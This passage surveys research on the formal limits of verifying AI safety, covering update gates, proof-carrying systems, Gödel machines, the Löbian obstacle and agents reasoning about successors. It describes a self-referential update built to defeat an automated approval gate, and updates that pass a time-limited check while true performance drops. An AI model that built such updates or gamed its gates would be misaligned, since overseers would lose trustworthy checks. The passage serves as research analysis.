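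The true claim in Vassilev's proof is "K(x) > n", where x is a blocked prompt. It concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, and a filter can block a prompt without calculating this. For example, a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts, including some of enormous complexity, and Chaitin's theorem applies to them. But a simple search for the word classifies every prompt correctly under this policy. The policy would be a poor one, since people can ask about bombs in other words, but Vassilev's theorem does not address the difficulty of writing a rule that captures what we want to block.

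Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a similar mistake in moving from a theorem to its corollary. Let x encode one decision by an AI system, including the situation, the system's response and the policy that applies, and let P(x) mean that the response complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for large enough n, a sound theory T proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n", where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. The corollary is that T cannot certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because certifying a decision only requires proving P(x), and T may be able to prove that x complies even if it cannot prove that x is complex.

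Minimum stopping distance is one of the policies Hasan mentions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² with 50 m of clear road ahead. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so the decision complies. If the record of the decision also contains a million bits of camera noise, K(x) is very large, but the calculation is the same. More generally, if a program can check whether a decision complies, then any theory containing Robinson arithmetic proves every true instance of "decision x complies", because the program's calculation can be written out as a proof in the theory.

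Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each decision. The proposal is sensible but conflicts with the corollary. If T really could not certify some compliant decisions, those decisions would have no proof in T to attach.

### Gates that approve updates

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) draw more careful conclusions in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They study an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automated gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate, which might be a test suite or another AI model, must always give an answer. It should accept all real improvements and nothing else.

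For their main theorem they use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it returns 1 on input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that the current program scores 0 and that someone proposes this update:

```
def update(x):
    if gate(current, text_of_update) == "accept":
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

If the gate accepts the update, the new program scores 0, so the update is not an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the new program would have scored 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Every automated gate therefore makes the wrong decision on at least one update.

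Moser and colleagues note that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, but their construction produces a specific update that defeats the gate. They extend the result to programs that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to gates that use randomness and err at most a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code may stop an attacker from writing the bad update, but the update still exists.

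The problem disappears if the score has a time limit. If a program scores 1 only when it returns 1 within T steps, and the gate examines a fixed number of proposals, the gate can score each proposal by running it for T steps. The self-referential update no longer works because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so the update runs out of time and scores 0.

Another option is to accept an update only if it comes with a proof that it is better. If the proof system is sound, this rule never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. Proving that an update improves on the current program requires proving that the current program scores 0, which may be because it runs forever. A program can list every update the rule would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. If the rule missed only finitely many real improvements, we could add them to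 that list and complete it. But no program can list all the real improvements, since we could use it to solve the halting problem.

This loss may matter little to an engineer. With this score, the gate misses an improvement only when the current program's failure is unprovable in the gate's theory. If the engineer has proved that the current program scores 0, then for any update that scores 1, a record of its run proves that score. With more ambitious scores, such as performance on every possible input, the update's own score may be unprovable.

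Moser and colleagues also describe a failure that involves no self-reference. Suppose there are four tasks, and the true score counts every correct answer, but the gate counts only those given within its time limit.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Score the gate sees | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
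| After two updates | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

Both updates meet the gate's criterion, but the system ends up solving half as many tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically retesting the system with a longer limit, which would reveal the slow correct answers that the updates removed. It is an open question how quickly such losses could grow if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

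### Systems that come with proofs

Some researchers want to require a proof of safety before an advanced AI system can run. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), propose building AI from components with proven safety properties and running it on hardware that enforces the requirements. David Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), describe a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

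Incompleteness is a weak objection to these proposals, because builders can discard any design that lacks a proof. They need only one useful design with a proof, and neither Gödel's theorems nor Rice's theorem rules that out. Several papers that start from impossibility theorems recommend something similar. Melo and colleagues want to assemble systems from proven parts, Hasan wants a proof with each decision, and Moser and colleagues recommend, among other methods, checks that sacrifice completeness for safety.

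Proof also avoids a limit on testing. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considers a classifier that returns 1 for every input above some threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests on inputs outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish an aligned classifier with threshold 0.04 from a misaligned one with threshold 0.06. Agarwal generalizes this into a barrier for any fast verifier, but the barrier applies only to verifiers that see only outputs. Someone who can read the classifier's code can compare the threshold with 0.05.

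Specifications are a more serious problem. In the example with four tasks, a proof that each update raises the score within the time limit would be valid, but the system would still get worse. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose works only as well as its judge, and they say defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A rule like "brake within the free distance" is easy to write down, but it is much less clear how to write "do not manipulate the user" so that a program can check it.

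World models can be wrong even when the specification is right. The proof about the car assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s². On a wet road where it manages only 3 m/s², it needs about 67 m to stop but has only 50 m, so it hits the obstacle even though the proof contains no error. A model for a system that deals with people would have to cover far more than friction. Yampolskiy quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who work on formal verification and warn that it may be impossible even to specify which features of the environment a model should include.

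The computation needed for proofs is a problem even for fixed networks. Agarwal points out that deployed language models have limited context and numerical precision, so they are not Turing-complete in the strict sense that Rice's theorem requires. The relevant result for them is that verifying simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Some faster tools never wrongly approve a network, but they cover only a limited region of inputs. Developers can look for designs that are easier to verify, but if those turn out to be much less capable than the ones they already know how to train, requiring proofs would mean giving up much of what makes advanced AI useful.

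## Can an AI that reasons by proof trust itself and its successors?

### A machine that proves before it changes

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a theoretical program that needs a proof before every change to itself. The program has two parts. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures success numerically and accounts for the computation used. This proof searcher looks for code that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that running the code now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, it runs the code, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

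If the machine is left unchanged, it will keep searching and might later find a better rewrite. A proof that adopting a rewrite now is better than leaving the machine unchanged therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. This is why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

He accepts that incompleteness limits the machine, which has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. One can construct environments in which it never proves any rewrite useful. This doesn't trouble him, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely improve software without proofs, by making a change, running the program and measuring the result.

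In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that works this way because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models themselves,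 from 2024 and early 2025, stayed fixed.

These gains came without a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is also better at modifying itself, and their system cannot change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems relax some of these limits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Hyperagents can also edit their own self-modification procedure, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that even the most sophisticated of these systems still depend on external benchmarks. They can therefore fail in the way Moser and colleagues describe, where every update passes the test but the system gets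 worse.

### The Löbian obstacle

If an agent could approve a successor by proof, that would be more reliable than testing it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that the obvious way to do this fails.

Suppose an agent, the parent, acts only when it has proved in a theory T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but thinks faster. Building the successor is an action, so the parent has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. Safe(a) means "action a is safe".

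1. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor does a, then □Safe(a), meaning that T proves a safe.
2. What it needs is that if the successor does a, then Safe(a).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(a) → Safe(a) only if T already proves Safe(a).

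If T proved the statement in step 3 for every possible action, it would also prove every action safe, including the harmful ones.

For each action the successor will take, T contains a proof of safety, because the successor will have found one. But the parent doesn't know in advance which actions these are. If it searched for the proofs itself, one action at a time, it would be doing the successor's thinking and would have no reason to build it.

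A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom "any action that T proves safe is safe". A parent that reasons in T₁ has the missing step as an axiom, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T. Adding the same kind of axiom about T₁ gives a theory T₂, whose users can approve successors that reason in T₁, and T₃ is built from T₂ in the same way. But an agent that starts with T₃ can have only three generations of successors this way, because the third reasons in T and cannot approve another that does.

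The descent may matter very little in practice. Anyone who trusts T has good reason to trust T₁, and so on up the series, so an engineer could start at level 10¹⁰⁰ and never run out of generations. The safety of a bridge or a braking system is also unlikely to depend on the difference between two such theories. The descent is more worrying as a sign that the model of self-trust is wrong, since an agent that is supposed to be improving has to give up part of its reasoning power each time it builds a successor.

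A Gödel machine can meet the same obstacle when a rewrite includes a proof searcher that will make further rewrites. It has one way to avoid this obstacle, because it only compares a rewrite with staying as it is. If the new version does exactly the same things with half the computation, the machine can prove that the two versions behave identically and that the new one has higher utility, without having to prove that its own theory is sound.

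### Trusting what one cannot predict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the parent to approve its successor without working out the successor's actions. If the parent could predict them all, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. They named this restriction the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to predict smarter minds. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a successor under this restriction. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win.

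Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification methods might show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. A general that has to run a whole war will devise strategies nobody listed beforehand, so the argument for trusting it must rest on how it reasons. Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to conclude that its successor's reasoning is sound because it resembles the agent's own, and the agent's own is sound. But by the second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem, a consistent formal theory cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound.

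The obstacle doesn't rule out self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved its own code without proving anything. A company that trains a new language model and tests it before release also avoids the obstacle, because it doesn't try to derive the new model's safety from the soundness of a theory that both share. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on Vingean reflection by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls it unlikely that real systems will work purely by proof, but defends the logical setting as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

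Even an agent that acts only on proofs can sometimes avoid the obstacle by choosing a different kind of successor. Suppose the successor is a car's controller that calculates the stopping distance before each manoeuvre and rejects any manoeuvre that needs more road than is free. The parent can prove once, for all speeds and distances, that any manoeuvre that passes this check is safe. The successor then relies on a calculation, not on the fact that T proves something, so step 3 never arises. This works only where someone can write down an adequate check in advance, which nobody can do for the artificial general.

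### Probabilities and oracles

In 1933, Alfred Tarski published a proof of another limit on formal theories. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. If it could, the diagonal lemma would produce a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". The definition would also make L equivalent to "L is true", so the theory would contradict itself.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in 2013 that a theory can come much closer to describing its own probabilities. Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. Under their reflection principle, if P(φ) lies strictly between rational numbers a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". They proved that some coherent P satisfies this principle for every φ.

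Consider what happens to a relative of the liar sentence. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "P(H) is less than 0.5".

- If P(H) were 0.3, P would be certain that P(H) lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of H, so P(H) would be 1.
- If P(H) were 0.7, P would be certain that P(H) lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0.

The same reasoning excludes every value except 0.5. If P(H) is 0.5, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(H) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and likewise for any smaller margin around 0.5. But it assigns only 0.5 to the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.5", because that sentence is equivalent to H. P therefore assigns certainty to its own value within any margin, but not to the exact value, and this prevents the contradiction.

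However, the proof shows that such a P exists without giving a practical way to calculate it. A reasoner can also know its own probabilities without trusting them. One might want P to satisfy a rule such as "given that I assign φ a probability of at least 0.5, φ is at least 50% likely". This rule fails for H, because given that P(H) is at least 0.5, H is false and its conditional probability is zero. Any rule with a sharp threshold allows a sentence like H. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors, which set probabilities like prices in a market, trust their later selves in a softened sense, where trust increases gradually around the threshold.

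Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano took a different approach in 2015, using reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and reports whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. For a program that always halts, the oracle must answer "yes" if the chance is above p and "no" if it is below, but it may answer at random if the chance is exactly p.

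A program can query the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then do the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". An oracle that always answered "yes" would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and one that always answered "no" would be wrong because the program would always output 1. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly 0.5, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that one oracle can handle all programs consistently. Agents that use it can reason about each other without an infinite regress, and when each maximizes its expected reward they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

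No program can compute a reflective oracle, so nobody can build one. The oracle also makes the original problem too easy, because a parent AI can use it to find out what its successor will do. Vingean reflection was meant to address cases where the parent can't find this out.

### Löb's theorem in decisions

Löb's theorem can also help agents that reason by proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get $1 each.

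Bárász and colleagues studied players in 2014 that are programs and can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, works like this:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if PA_proves("opponent cooperates with fairbot"):
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot plays a copy of itself. Let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes C true exactly when PA proves C. This seems to allow two outcomes. Either PA proves C and both copies cooperate, or it doesn't and both defect.

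PA can verify what the code does, so it proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves C. Each copy finds the proof and cooperates. The programs don't have to be identical. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates" and B the sentence "the second program cooperates", where A is equivalent to □B and B to □A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so both are true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".

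As written, FairBot may never return "defect", because it could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit on the length of proofs. With a large enough limit, two bounded FairBots still cooperate. The result requires each player to have the other's actual code. FairBot is also not an ideal player, since it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when defecting would earn it an extra dollar. Soares and Fallenstein regard this work as a promising start on how agents should reason about one another.

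The same theorem can lead an agent to a bad decision about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The 5-and-10 problem is a small example. An agent that knows its own code may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It searches for a proof in T of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

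This rule looks reasonable. But let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose that T proves S. The agent finds a proof of the required form and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2, so T proves □S → S.
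4. By Löb's theorem, T proves S, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5.

S is true, and its proof is valid. The mistake is to treat S as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the $10, when its second half is true only because the agent doesn't take it. One repair is to have the agent first look for a proof that it will not take a particular bill, and take that bill at once if it finds one. If T is sound, the agent never finds such a proof. But T cannot prove that the agent will never find one, so T can no longer derive step 1, and the argument for S fails. This repair fixes the example but doesn't explain how an agent should reason about actions it will not take, which Soares and Fallenstein listed as an open problem in 2014.

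### Self-trust without proof

Researchers disagreed early on about whether the obstacle matters for agents that use probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows Stuart Armstrong, who noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Much depends on how certain the agent must be before it acts. If it acts only on statements to which it assigns probability 1, and its certainty obeys the same three conditions as □, Löb's theorem applies to it as it does to a formal theory. But an agent that weighs expected gains and losses doesn't need to be certain that its successor is sound.

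Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose that someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $10. On tails, he gives you $100 if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that looks only at its present situation refuses. Before the toss, however, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average, so an agent that expects to refuse would want to rewrite itself. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

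For a version of this theory that chooses one action at a time, Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their model, a modification forces a particular action in a later situation. The agent knows only that, if unmodified, it will then choose whatever has the highest expected utility, but it expects this choice to be at least as good as any it could force now. Unlike the reflective oracle, this argument is consistent with the Vingean principle, since the agent doesn't have to know which actions it will take.

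The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also have no problems coordinating with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or a red button on two occasions, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red now, and would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand to press green.

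Demski and colleagues are most critical of the assumption that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew what the choice was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Their proof also assumes the agent can calculate expectations about its own expectations, and they think a realistic version would have to build on logical induction or something like it. They say theorems of this kind are far from offering significant practical advice on AI safety.

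Demski has since moved towards a model closer to what happens at AI companies. According to his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, and is trying to work out when one should trust the other.
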